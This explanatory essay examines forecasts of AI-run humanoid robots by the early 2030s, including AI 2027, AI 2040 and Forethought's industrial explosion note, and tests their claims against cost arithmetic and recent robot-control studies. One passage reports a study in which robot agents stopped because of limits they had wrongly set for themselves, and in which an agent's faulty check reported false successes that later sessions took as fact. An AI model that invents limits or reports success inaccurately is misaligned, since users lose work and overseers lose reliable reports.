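# Forecasts of AI-operated humanoid robots: how they are justified and how they are tested

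## What the forecasts say and the terms needed to judge them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms, two hands and two legs, so that it can work where people work. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but mostly arms that repeat fixed movements in a space arranged around them. Since the early 2020s, companies in the United States and China have been trying to build humanoids controlled by neural networks related to the ones behind chatbots, so that a single machine could take instructions in plain language and do many different jobs. Some groups that forecast AI progress expect this to work soon. In their forecasts, AI systems run robots in factories, mines, power plants and building sites by the early 2030s, about as well as people do that work or better.

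Most of these accounts are scenario forecasts, which are dated stories of how events could unfold, detailed enough that a reader can find the assumptions and dispute them. The stories are mainly about software and governments and tend to give robots only a few sentences, but much of the plot depends on them. An AI that can out-think everyone but cannot dig ore or replace a transformer still needs people to do that work. In the scenarios' later chapters, most people are out of paid work and factories build more factories, which requires machines that can do the physical work instead.

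### How an AI operates a robot

Robot control usually has layers that run at different speeds. The top layer, the planner, uses camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" to choose the next action, such as picking up the nearest cup. The planner can take a second or more to choose, and a large language model that also accepts images can fill this role.

Moving a robot's arm requires a control loop, a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. If a wet glass starts to slip, the hand holding it must tighten its grip within a small fraction of a second, so the loop has to run many times a second. The electronics that hold each joint in position commonly run hundreds of cycles a second or more. The part of the arm that touches the work, such as a hand, gripper, suction cup or welding torch, is called the end effector. A good controller cannot make up for an end effector that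 has no sense of touch or too few moving parts for the job.

Many current systems use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Some designs use one such network for the whole job, while others pair a large, slow model for planning with a small, fast one for movement. This pairing matters for forecasts because it determines where the computers go. The planner can tolerate some delay, so it can run in a distant data centre, but the model that controls movement has to run on or near the robot because it must react quickly, for example when a glass slips, even if the connection is poor. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best known of the scenarios, describes a split of this kind. Large AIs in data centres control the robots remotely, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on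 a smaller AI in its body, which is smart enough for "most simple jobs". A reader commenting under *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar design, in which a language model gives orders to a separate motor controller that only has to follow simple instructions and report important surprises. The commenter infers that there is "not really much doubt" that engineers can develop such a controller. This doesn't follow, because the controller would also have to handle fast physical reactions such as catching a slipping glass, which may be difficult even when the instructions are simple.

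Engineers have three main ways to train the movement layer, and often mix them. One is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, through a headset or a pair of matching arms, while the robot records its camera images and joint movements. The network then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Another is simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without damaging hardware, though simulated friction, cloth and cable never behave exactly as they do in reality. The third is trial and error, in simulation or on real robots, with a reward for successful attempts. Companies also use teleoperation to get work done, which causes confusion because a person may be controlling the robot in a video of it folding shirts.

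The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) calls the cost and time of collecting robot training data a significant bottleneck. It notes that developers of language models train on trillions of tokens (fragments of words) from text that already exists on the internet, while robots need new records of vision, touch, precise motion and physical contact.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and these abilities are so refined that people do not notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because humans are not especially good at it. Moravec's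 observation is a reason not to assume that an AI that can do things only brilliant people can do can also do what any labourer can, though it does not mean that machines must stay clumsy.

### What each scenario assumes

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and robots arrive quickly in both. In the slowdown ending, the United States and China announce special economic zones in February 2028 where AIs can build up industry without the usual permits. Superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in every field, follows in April. In May the new robots "match or exceed human dexterity for most movement types", and one passes the Coffee Test, proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by entering an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee. There are too few robots to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon has priority in getting them. By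 2029, "Robots become commonplace." The race ending has no similar statement about dexterity, but its factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

In *AI 2027*, the robots come after superintelligence and because of it. AIs design them, direct the suppliers by phone and watch each factory worker through a camera to say where the next part goes. Kokotajlo gave the same order of events in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said superintelligent systems would be limited by how little they could do in the physical world, so they would pour resources into robotics and convert car factories, much as governments did in wartime. The robot date in *AI 2027* is therefore the superintelligence date plus a short interval, so any delay to superintelligence also delays the robots.

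Kokotajlo and colleagues also address the shortage of training data. They grant in a note that even superhuman designers need real-world experiments. But they assume that these designers need far fewer than human experts would, that simulation has become excellent, and that by 2027 several companies, including Tesla, have produced large fleets of robots that supply data. Anyone can check the last assumption without taking a view on superintelligence, because it is a prediction about ordinary companies.

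Kokotajlo and colleagues describe much of their scenario as guesswork and say that it becomes less grounded after 2026. In notes they later revised, they explain that the story shows roughly their mode, the single most likely course, and that their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2028 to 2035. AGI has many definitions. The most useful one for judging robot forecasts is remote-capable AI, meaning an AI that can do any job a person can do through a computer, at competitive cost. This definition leaves open whether such an AI could also run a robot, though AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* states flatly that it could.

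In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that agreement. If robots then followed as closely as they do in *AI 2027*, highly dexterous ones would appear at the very start of the 2030s.

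In a passage of *AI 2040* quoted in the LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040*, countries agree to confine AI-enabled industry to monitored zones and limit the growth of robot production to fourfold a year, which caps the United States at 80 million robots in 2032. Demand exceeds the cap, so a permit for one robot costs on the order of $200,000.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to critique the plan while the team was writing it, complained that readers cannot easily tell which parts the authors believe and which they merely want. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that many readers had the same trouble, and that Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, answered by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some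 of the writing, explains that America makes only good choices in the story and everyone else behaves naturally, which allows a rough sorting. The ceiling, the zones and the permits are choices, so they belong to the recommendation. How well robots work in 2032 and how badly factory owners want them are predictions. The permit price is a prediction that depends on the recommendation, since it is what the authors expect to happen under rules they would like to see.

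The same goes for the social picture. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo describes people living in apartment buildings put up by "armies of robots", and the scenario has only 8% of Americans still in jobs by 2036–37. *AI 2040* gives the whole plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Anyone who cites 80 million American robots in 2032 as "the AI 2040 forecast" is therefore citing one detail of a future that its authors think improbable. However, the scenario rests on a bold forecast that by 2032 robots would be good enough for the market to want more than 80 million of them. This is in one respect bolder than anything in *AI 2027*, because these robots do not depend on superintelligence. The AIs of *AI 2040* match top human experts only around 2035, three years after the ceiling starts to limit the number of robots. *A Short Summary of AI 2040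 Plan A* admires the plan but still wishes that the team had "explained their robotics automation forecasts in more detail".

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is a self-described rough note, more theoretical than narrative. It predicts that physical work will be automated after mental work, for reasons close to Moravec's: mental tasks, especially in AI research, are less varied, produce far more data and avoid the frictions of the physical world. It describes three stages. In the first, AIs direct human labourers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones, which could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots gradually replace the labourers until they outperform the best humans at every task. The third stage is very small machines.

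The opening clause of an appendix assumes that "AI can manipulate robots as well as humans can manipulate their bodies". The note gives no date for this. It estimates that a robot economy would then grow with an initial doubling time of about a year. The note therefore does not support forecasts of robots in the early 2030s, although people cite it in connection with them.

*Android Dreams*, published on 13 November 2025, is the only one of the four that is mainly about robots. Its author had spent the previous year building AI for robots at Optimus, Tesla's humanoid programme, and at the robotics company Dyna. The essay calls robotics "the hardest domain of AI" but still predicts Embodied General Intelligence (EGI), its term for the robotic counterpart of AGI. The launch message, reproduced on the web page *AI for Robots Future Predictions*, predicts EGI in 2031 and more robots than people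 by 2045. The essay adds that AI-controlled robots will make up half of the world's GDP by 2045. An insider knows things that outside forecasters do not, such as how often the robots fail in routine use. The inside view therefore deserves attention, but not automatic deference, because people who build a technology for a living also tend to believe in it.

### Four claims that run together

"Robots will do physical work by 2032" can mean at least four things: that robots can do the work (capability), that they can do it for less than it costs to pay a person (profitability), that manufacturers build them in large numbers (production), or that employers and households across the economy have them working (use). Each can be true while the next is false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

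Forecasts skip the step from capability to profitability more often than any other, though a robot that can do a job may still cost more than a worker. The cost of one worker-hour of output is the robot's hourly cost, including any human help, divided by its speed relative to a worker and by its success rate, the share of attempts that end as specified. If a robot costs $100,000, a round figure that Forethought uses, and runs 6,000 hours a year for three years, it costs about $5.60 an hour. A remote helper on $20 an hour who steps in for fifteen minutes of every hour would add $5. If the robot works at half human speed and succeeds nine times in ten, a worker-hour of output costs about $23.50, compared with roughly $20 for an American labourer on Forethought's figure of $40,000 a year. At full human speed, the same output would cost under $12, making the robot cheaper than the labourer. These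 figures understate the robot's cost because they leave out repairs, electricity and whatever it breaks when it fails.

Forethought's version is much more optimistic. Forethought assumes that a robot produces six times as much as an average worker, with a factor of three for working day and night and a factor of two for skill, so it earns back its $100,000 price in about five months. Forethought calls this hypothetical unrealistic, since it assumes that robots able to do every physical task as well as a person suddenly appear. The permit price in *AI 2040* rests on a similar assumption about output. A buyer who pays $200,000 for a permit and another $100,000 for the robot spends the equivalent of seven and a half years of that labourer's pay. The purchase makes sense only if the robot does the work of several people or if wages have risen a lot by 2032. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040*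 thinks that, on the plan's assumptions, permits would cost even more.

Production is a separate hurdle because robots cannot be copied like software. In *How fast could robot production scale up*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière point out that even if robot skill took a large leap, output would take time to catch up, since factory workers have to make each machine from physical parts. Forethought expects years to pass between the first perfect humanoid and the millionth. *AI 2027* has production reaching a million robots a month within the year.

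Widespread use comes last, and the scenarios differ on how long it takes, even though they use similar terms. *AI 2027* puts about a year between human-level dexterity and robots being commonplace, while *Android Dreams* puts fourteen years between EGI and robots producing half of world output. Someone could accept the 2031 date for capability and still expect work in 2035 to look fairly familiar. The reviewer of *AI 2040*, however, expects faster adoption of robots than the plan depicts and, assuming no regulation, gives a median date of 2031 for a large labour shock.

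People sometimes use the same name for a still stronger claim. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR describes "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems joined to factories, mines, chip plants and the robots that run them, with no need for human thought or labour. Cotra thinks this is close to imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, the journalist she is talking with, thinks it may never happen. An economy could use robots nearly everywhere and still fall well short of self-sufficiency, because it would need people for the last few jobs that only they can do.

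### Does "humanoid" mean humanoid?

Forecasters who write "humanoid" often mean any machine general enough to take over a person's job, and they use the human shape to illustrate that generality. The habit is understandable because the forecasts are about replacing labour, which is naturally counted in workers, and a machine shaped like a worker suggests a one-for-one comparison of wages and output.

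A literally human shape also has practical advantages. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid because most physical equipment today is designed for human workers. Stairs, ladders, door handles, valves and hand tools are all built for a body of a certain height with hands at the end of its arms, so a robot with that shape can use them without changes to the workplace. The shape also helps with training, since a teleoperator's movements transfer more directly to a body like their own.

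The objection is that the humanoid form's advantage is temporary and perhaps smaller than it looks. Legs add to a robot's price and energy use, and a robot on legs can fall over. On a flat factory floor, wheels do the same job. Past automation seldom copied the worker; a dishwasher, for example, sprays plates instead of holding and scrubbing them. Forethought itself expects large efficiency gains once designers drop the requirement of human compatibility. *AI 2027* says in a note that many of its "robots" cannot move at all and are better described as new machine tools or laboratory equipment. Its forecast of a million units a month covers humanoids, autonomous vehicles and assembly-line machinery together, so it does not directly contradict Forethought's slower forecast for humanoids.

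Whether a humanoid shape makes sense for robots in the early 2030s probably depends on where they work. There is a real case for it in an existing power plant or a half-finished building, because these were laid out for people. But an AI that designed a new factory in a special economic zone together with its machines would have little reason to put legs on many of them. *AI 2027* sends much of its robot output to new factories, so the scenario's own logic favours other shapes.

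To judge a forecast, a reader needs to know which kinds of robot it covers, but doesn't need to settle which shape will win. If wheeled machines with two arms run most warehouses in 2033, a forecast of "humanoids in most warehouses" will be wrong as worded, even though everything its author cared about happened. Denain and Rivière avoid this problem by listing the types they count: humanoids, four-legged robots, arms, wheeled robots and drones. Governments would face the same problem if they ever negotiated a ceiling on robots. The reviewer of *AI 2040* predicts "important disputes over how to define 'robot'" in that case, since a factory owner could save $200,000 by classifying a machine as a conveyor.

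### A checklist, and one sentence put through it

Human-level physical competence needs a testable definition. A workable one is that a robot does a stated set of physical tasks without human help, at the success rate, speed and cost of a trained human worker. The following list breaks this definition into its parts and adds what any forecast needs.

| Item | What the forecast should state |
|---|---|
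| Task set | A list of tasks, or a rule for drawing them, fixed before the test, and the kind of workplace |
| Hardware | Which robots count, whether prototypes qualify, and what computers and connection they may use |
| Success rate | The share of attempts that must end as specified, and who decides |
| Speed | Time per task, compared with a trained worker |
| Cost | Full cost per finished task, with repairs and supervision |
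| Human help allowed | The intervention rate, meaning how often a person may step in per hour or per task, teleoperation included |
| Date | The day by which it must have happened |
| Probability | A number, and any condition attached to it |

*AI 2027* states, "The new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most movement types." This claim is a fair one to test because it is among the most specific in any of these scenarios.

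The task set is the forecast's weakest point. A movement type is something like a pinch, a twist or a reach overhead, and jobs consist of many of them in sequence. Suppose robots match people on 90% of movement types, which counts as "most", and a job draws on ten types at random. The chance that a robot can manage all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A robot could therefore satisfy the forecast and still be unable to finish most jobs. It could also be far more useful than that if the movements it lacks are rare. The forecast includes no list of types and no weighting, so readers cannot tell which is the case.

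The forecast covers "the new robots", a group that includes vehicles and immobile machine tools, for which human dexterity is not a sensible test. The term presumably refers here to the humanoids and other machines with arms. It is unclear whether a robot must pass while offline, using only the smaller AI in its body. "Match" implies a human success rate, but none is given. Dexterity may or may not include speed. The forecast sets no limit on cost, and the surrounding text offers little guidance, because the Pentagon is the first customer and price is hardly a constraint. It also sets no limit on human help, although people are still installing equipment in the same factories.

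The Coffee Test is more specific because it names a task and a setting. But it doesn't set a time limit or say how many kitchens the robot must succeed in, so a robot that succeeds once after forty minutes would pass, as would one that succeeds in every kitchen on the street in four minutes each.

The robot forecast is clearly dated May 2028, though only in the slowdown ending. It has no stated probability, and the authors' remark about their mode does not supply one, because the most likely single course of events can still be unlikely. Their medians do allow a rough bound. An author whose median for AGI was 2030 thought AGI by May 2028 less likely than not, and must have thought the robot forecast even less likely, unless it could come true without AGI.

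Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. With them, the forecast might read: "By 31 May 2028, at least one robot model on general sale, of any shape, will complete 95% of attempts at each of fifty listed tasks from assembly, maintenance and construction. It will do so in workplaces new to it, without human help, taking no more time and costing no more per finished task than a trained worker." Other numbers would work as well as fifty and 95%. This version is much harder to satisfy than the original, and Kokotajlo and colleagues might fairly reply that they never meant anything so strict. They would then have to say which conditions they would relax, and by how much.

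## The argument that an AI able to do remote work can also operate robots

Most forecasts of capable robots in the early 2030s start from AI in general and reach robots by inference. The inference is that a system good enough to replace people at their desks would soon be good enough to run machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the case in the August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, where it supports a calculation of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Its premises are roughly these:

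1. A remote-capable AI can, by definition, do every remote job at competitive cost.
2. Doing all of those jobs takes spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning.
3. People have done skilled physical work through remotely controlled machines since the late 1940s, so a machine under competent control can do skilled work.
4. An AI with the abilities listed in the second premise could supply that control, either directly or through faster software that it writes or trains.

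If all four hold, an AI that can do remote work could do skilled physical work as soon as it had suitable machines. This conclusion doesn't include a date, so a forecast of robots by 2032 needs a separate estimate of when AGI will arrive. Binder thinks current systems are not close to AGI, reports failing to automate his own job with them, and says nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

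Driving a robot through a headset is a job that people do through a computer, so remote-capable AI, taken literally, already includes robot operation. This makes the argument valid but useless, because an AI that wrote software and designed bridges but kept dropping cups when operating a robot would not yet count as AGI. Binder considers the opposite definition, which excludes machine operation so that AGI covers only programming and paperwork. He grants that such a system is logically possible but doubts that technology will develop that way.

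The argument assumes its conclusion if "remote work" includes operating robots, so the term has to mean desk work. Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also mostly about desk work. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo supports his short timeline with the length of coding tasks that AIs can complete and the revenue of AI companies, neither of which measures anything about robots.

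### The skills that desk work requires

Binder gives mechanical engineering and animation as examples of demanding remote work. Both need spatial reasoning and some grasp of how objects move. A mechanical engineer, for example, needs to foresee whether a bracket will jam a hinge.

Fewer remote jobs require real-time control. An animator can spend an afternoon on two seconds of a falling glass, and an engineer can run a stress simulation overnight. An AI could do both jobs well by thinking slowly, using simulation software and checking the result before delivering it, but none of that would help it catch a real glass. Some remote jobs, such as flying drones or directing air traffic, do require quick reactions, but there are few of them, and an AI could take over nearly all remote work by value without them. So the claim about real-time control holds mainly for jobs that already resemble operating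 a robot.

The claim about learning is stronger. Binder points out that a person at unfamiliar controls becomes passable within hours and proficient within months, and expects an AI capable of remote work to do the same. Current models show early signs of this. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms without help from a robot-specific model. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at five hard tasks, and in 86% when given a worked demonstration with video frames, written steps and an expert's recorded movements. That is a large gain without any training, though each figure comes from only fifty attempts. Video frames alone produced no gain, whereas people learn a lot by watching.

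Models can also learn the wrong thing quickly. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let AI agents practise on a real two-armed robot for up to twelve hours per task, then examined 116 later attempts that failed or only partly succeeded. In three quarters of them, the robot stopped because of a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen for itself, typically after a single mishap in practice. One agent had concluded that the arm could not reach past 49 centimetres, but tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 56. Apprentices make similar mistakes, but they usually work beside someone who can correct them.

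### Teleoperation as evidence that control is the missing part

Engineers developed the first remote manipulators to handle radioactive material from behind thick shielding. Binder also cites surgical robots and the remotely controlled submersibles that people use to build underwater structures. All of these machines do skilled work without any judgement of their own. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but because they could not see or think, someone had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Binder concludes that the hardware is adequate but has lacked a capable controller.

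Nobody disputes that people have done skilled work by teleoperating machines, which makes this the best established of the premises. Its implications for AI are less clear, partly because the operators were human. A surgeon controlling a robot uses intelligence, but also motor skills developed since infancy. Teleoperation therefore doesn't show that the abilities people use to pass exams are the ones they use to control the machine, and Moravec's observation about one-year-olds is a reason to suspect that they aren't.

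If existing machines under human control could do most manual work well, companies should be hiring people in low-wage countries to operate them over the internet, but such jobs are rare. Binder explains this by saying that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. The costs support this explanation if remotely controlled robots are slow enough. The $100,000 robot in the earlier cost example comes to about $5.60 an hour. If an operator abroad earns $5 an hour and the robot works as fast as a labourer on site, an hour's worth of labour costs $10.60, about half the American wage of $20. If the robot works at half that speed, the same labour costs $21.20, slightly more than the American wage.

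Remote manual labour could be rare because teleoperated robots are capable but slow, because they break down often, or because their hands are too crude for most jobs. Its rarity therefore can't show whether the robots are limited by their control or their bodies. It is evidence against the strongest version of the premise, that today's robots would match humans at physical work, including in speed and cost, if a competent mind controlled them. Some of the slowness probably comes from the interface, which gives the operator a narrow view, a delayed connection and little or no sense of touch. An AI running on the robot itself would avoid the delay but not the lack of touch.

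### How a slow model could run a fast hand

Binder accepts that large models are too slow for the control loop but doesn't regard this as a hard limit, because he thinks models may eventually run so much faster than people that the problem disappears. Until then, he relies on the familiar pairing of a large planner with a small, fast movement model. He expects the small model's skill to be fairly easy to acquire, because a grasp or a fine adjustment takes only a second or two, so a fleet of arms or a simulator can run through vast numbers of them. In factories, he imagines arms that mostly follow prepared routines, some programmed by the AI itself, with the most powerful model stepping in when something goes wrong.

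On this view, an AI can operate a robot by making something that reacts in time, even if the AI itself does not. Wang and colleagues compared three ways for a model to operate a robot. The model can choose every command as the robot runs, write a program that then runs the robot alone, or collect successful runs and use them to train a vision-language-action model.

GPT-6 Astra did best when it controlled the robot live. It scored 88% on five physical tasks, against 41% for the programs it had written in advance, partly because it could check the scene again and correct mistakes. But live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes of robot time, against 3.8 for the programs. Each score also rests on one practice run, and the live version was tested on only five scenes per task. The tasks also suited slow control, because bananas, cups and blocks stay where they are between the model's moves.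 In the set-up that Zhou and colleagues used, the model could by default move an arm at most ten centimetres before it had to stop and choose its next move, which would be too slow for a slipping glass.

A coding agent can write and refine a program that then handles a robot's high-frequency control without the agent. Wang and colleagues report that an agent working this way with a 22-jointed robot hand learned within two and a half hours to type on a number pad at over five keys a second. It typed the first hundred digits of π three times and got one digit wrong in total. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) describes the same division of labour.

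The drawback is that the model is no longer involved when circumstances change. Such a program calculates an object's location from its position in the camera image, assuming the camera hasn't moved. When Wang and colleagues moved the camera in simulation, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, compared with 69% for a trained vision-language-action model. This suggests that training adds some robustness, but it rarely added skill. Across 305 simulated tasks, the trained model did better than the programs that had supplied its training examples on 15 and worse on 126.

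These results partly support Binder's hope that brute force will produce dexterity. In the hardest group of tasks, the trained model succeeded 94% of the time on tasks with 300 or more successful examples to learn from, and about 21% of the time on tasks with fewer than 50. Some of that gap must come from differences in difficulty, because easier tasks yield more successes to copy. Even so, examples clearly help, and a person or machine has to produce them.

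In these experiments, people still supplied much of the fast layer by giving the agents ready-made software for finding objects in images, calculating joint angles and moving the arms. According to *SimEX* (2026), robot code that a model writes in one pass often depends on carefully designed functions like these from the user. A remote-capable AI could by definition write ordinary software, so it should be able to write many of these functions itself, though it is much less certain that it could write good ones for cable or cloth. The speed problem looks solvable where the work stays still or repeats, but there is little evidence so far that it can be solved where contact shifts quickly and unpredictably.

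### Reasoning about a movement and making it

Some failures are unrelated to speed. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had to put a mug in a microwave and close it. It interpreted the task correctly but kept trying to grasp from above, although the microwave door was in the way. When given a recorded demonstration, it turned the arm to a workable angle and finished the task. The researchers then built tasks that are simple to understand but require exact alignment and a combination of turning and shifting. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11.1% of its attempts at them.

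Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in grasping. In their hardest simulated tasks, the object's distance, its rotation and the surrounding clutter barely predicted whether an attempt would succeed. Among attempts where the programs had recorded the gripper's width, the gripper had closed on empty air in 78% of the failures and 18% of the successes. Networks trained specially for robots may have a version of the same problem. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes them as rich in knowledge of what to do but often lacking an explicit model of how the scene changes as they act.

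This bears on physical prediction, the skill that the ability to do desk work is supposed to guarantee. An AI might pass as a mechanical engineer by using the right software and still fail to foresee that its own arm will hit a door. GPT-6 Astra gives us a reason not to assume that an AI with one of these skills has the other. It isn't a counterexample to Binder's claim, though, because that claim concerns an AI that can do all remote work, which GPT-6 Astra can't yet do.

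The best reply is that the model fails partly because of how it receives information. On five tasks that depend on touch, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 14% of attempts with camera images alone, 30% when it also received pictures from the touch sensors, and 50% when it received the forces as written numbers. The model could evidently reason about contact when it had the information in a usable form, though it still failed in half of those attempts.

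### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Much manual skill is tacit, meaning that people who have it can't fully explain it. For example, an electrician knows how tight a terminal screw should feel. The objection is that if AIs learn mostly from text, they won't have learned any of this skill.

Binder replies that editors and engineers, like manual workers, rely on tacit knowledge, so an AI that could do every remote job would already have shown that it can acquire such knowledge. Many copies of the AI could learn in parallel and share what they learned with all the others. He also doubts that text and video leave out as much know-how as people suppose, but he gives no argument for this.

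The argument from remote work is weaker than it looks. Millions of marked-up drafts record editors' judgement, but almost nothing records an electrician's feel for a screw, so an AI would have to learn that by practising on a machine with a suitable sensor. The stronger part of the reply is that what one machine learns can be copied to others, and there is now some evidence for this. The agents that Wang and colleagues studied saved useful code and notes in a library after each task. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, scored 46.9% with no library and 60.6% with one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had built. In one case, an agent found that a bowl was wider than its gripper and learned to pinch the rim. The library stored this small piece of manual know-how as a written routine, which 66 later programs reused.

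Errors carry over between sessions in the same way. One agent wrote a check for whether an object was in place. The check reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. The agent saved the check's result as a fact, and every later session started with it. That run's final score was 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

A reader of *AI 2040* who has spent a lot of time in industrial environments makes a more pointed form of the objection. In this reader's experience, general human intelligence is often not enough in a factory, and even basic tasks need domain experts. The reader gives the example of folding sheet metal, which they consider brutally difficult as a machine-learning problem. One reason is that metal springs back slightly after a bend, by an amount that varies with the alloy, the thickness and the direction in which the mill rolled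 the sheet. An experienced operator compensates by bending the sheet a little too far, then adjusts after a trial piece.

The example shows that a bright newcomer can't do the work straight away, so a forecast that treats intelligence as the only ingredient will be too early. But machines might still acquire the expertise. Some bending machines already measure the angle during the bend and correct it, so a sensor does part of what the operator did by feel. Binder estimates that people need at most several thousand hours to master even the hardest machines. If a hundred machines split 5,000 hours of practice and shared what they learned perfectly, each would need only 50 hours. In practice the sharing would be imperfect, because machines and materials differ, and someone would have to supply a hundred machines and a lot of scrap metal. The reader guesses that a big industrial robotics company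 founded today would reach maturity around 2040, but that guess also covers permits, logistics and competition, so it is weaker evidence about robot skill than it appears.

### From automated AI research to robots

Another reader asked the *AI 2040* team what would happen if capable robots lagged well behind the automation of mental work. The team's reply was that the two are "correlated", and that anyone who thinks AI companies are close to fully automating AI research should also think the companies are probably close to having robots that can reliably build and run power plants, chip factories and mines.

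AIs' skill at research could be correlated with their skill at controlling robots for two reasons. The same general methods and learning ability could make AIs good at both, or AIs could take over AI research first and then use their research skill to solve robotics. The reply is ambiguous between the two.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If desk work and robotics improve through a common cause, robots should already be improving roughly in step with AI's progress at desk work, and a ban on automated AI research would not necessarily hold them back. Under a causal chain, robots could stay mediocre until AI research is automated and then improve very fast. *AI 2027* relies on the chain, but *AI 2040* can't rely on it as much, because its governments prohibit a runaway burst of automated research and capable robots still arrive by 2032. Its robot forecast requires either a common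 cause or substantial ordinary progress in robotics.

The investment blog Bayesian Investor (July 2026) argues that progress on mental and physical tasks has a common cause. It argues that AI crossed a threshold of general-purpose learning about a decade ago, that the rapid gains on mental tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that robots will match a typical worker at general labour around the end of this decade. In this view, robot software mainly needs more computing power and data, and the main constraint is ordinary hardware engineering. Binder reaches a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite diagnosis, that the hardware is good enough but the control isn't. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reader who accepted both accounts of what remains to be done would expect delays in both hardware and control.

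The best evidence for a common cause comes from Wang and colleagues, who ranked five language models by their success on simulated robot tasks and compared the ranking with an index of general ability. The order matched in four of five groups of tasks. Small differences in general ability corresponded to large differences in robot performance, with two models one point apart on the index scoring 15 percentage points apart on the hardest group. However, the models did these tasks by writing code, so those that code well had an advantage that may not extend to manual skill in general. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers trained nine openly available vision-language models on robot data to control robots. The models' relative performance was inconsistent across sets of robot tasks, which is not what a single underlying ability would produce. Forethought also expects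 robots to need more than general ability. Its first stage is therefore AI-directed human labour, because directing people requires only cognitive advances.

### Whether AI researchers could solve robotics

Kokotajlo defends the causal chain in the first of his interviews with 80,000 Hours. He imagines Tesla's Optimus robot connected to a data centre, with superintelligences steering its arms to weld one part and screw in the next. He says robotics has made decent progress with human researchers and will progress much faster with a million superintelligences working on it. He argues that they would learn to operate the robots quickly because superintelligence, as he defines it, needs no more data than a person does. That last step is true by definition, but it is uncertain whether AI research can produce such a system.

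The main objection is that experiments take time. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* points out that researchers can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, while a better robot algorithm must be tested on real robots, which is slower and more expensive. Better simulators would help only partly, because new touch sensors and artificial muscles need physical prototypes, and simulation is an imperfect substitute for testing whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use. If every new version needs a month-long test and its design depends on the previous test's results, even a very clever designer can try at most twelve versions a year. Running tests in parallel, or making them shorter and harsher, would ease this limit but not remove it.

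This objection is already weakening for control software. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents run their own experiments at stations, each with a robot and a computer. The agents first set up a way to reset the scene and check the result, with feedback from people, and then improve the robot's behaviour by trial and error. They reached 99% success on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. Such experiments can run overnight without an engineer.

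Hardware is further behind, because an AI that designs a new part, such as a hand, still needs people to make it. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), coding agents designed every robot, but the researchers built and tested all the physical ones and judged the results from video.

A reader's comment under the Inference Magazine article argues that the research on robot control could be skipped. It reasons that people learn to use an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so an AI far beyond human ability should be able to pilot one directly, and that if it couldn't, there had been no real intelligence explosion. This is a good answer to the worry that research on control would be slow. But it replaces the causal chain with Binder's argument, which has weak points of its own, because the robot still has to be good enough and something still has to run the fast control loop.

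A numerical example shows how much the link supports the robot forecast. 80,000 Hours gives the end of 2028 as Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, which implies a 50% chance of automation by then. Suppose, using invented figures, that robots able to build and run power plants have a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2031 if the automation happens on time, and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 37.5%. Timely automation makes the robots four times as likely, a strong correlation, but the robot forecast is still more likely to fail than to succeed. Someone 90% sure of the automation would get 55.5%. The result depends mostly on the 60% figure, and the *AI 2040* team's reply amounts to asserting that this figure is high.

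### What would refute each premise

The premise that a remote-capable AI can do all remote work is true by definition, so no result could refute it. The other premises are empirical claims, as are both readings of the link to AI research.

| Claim | Standing | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
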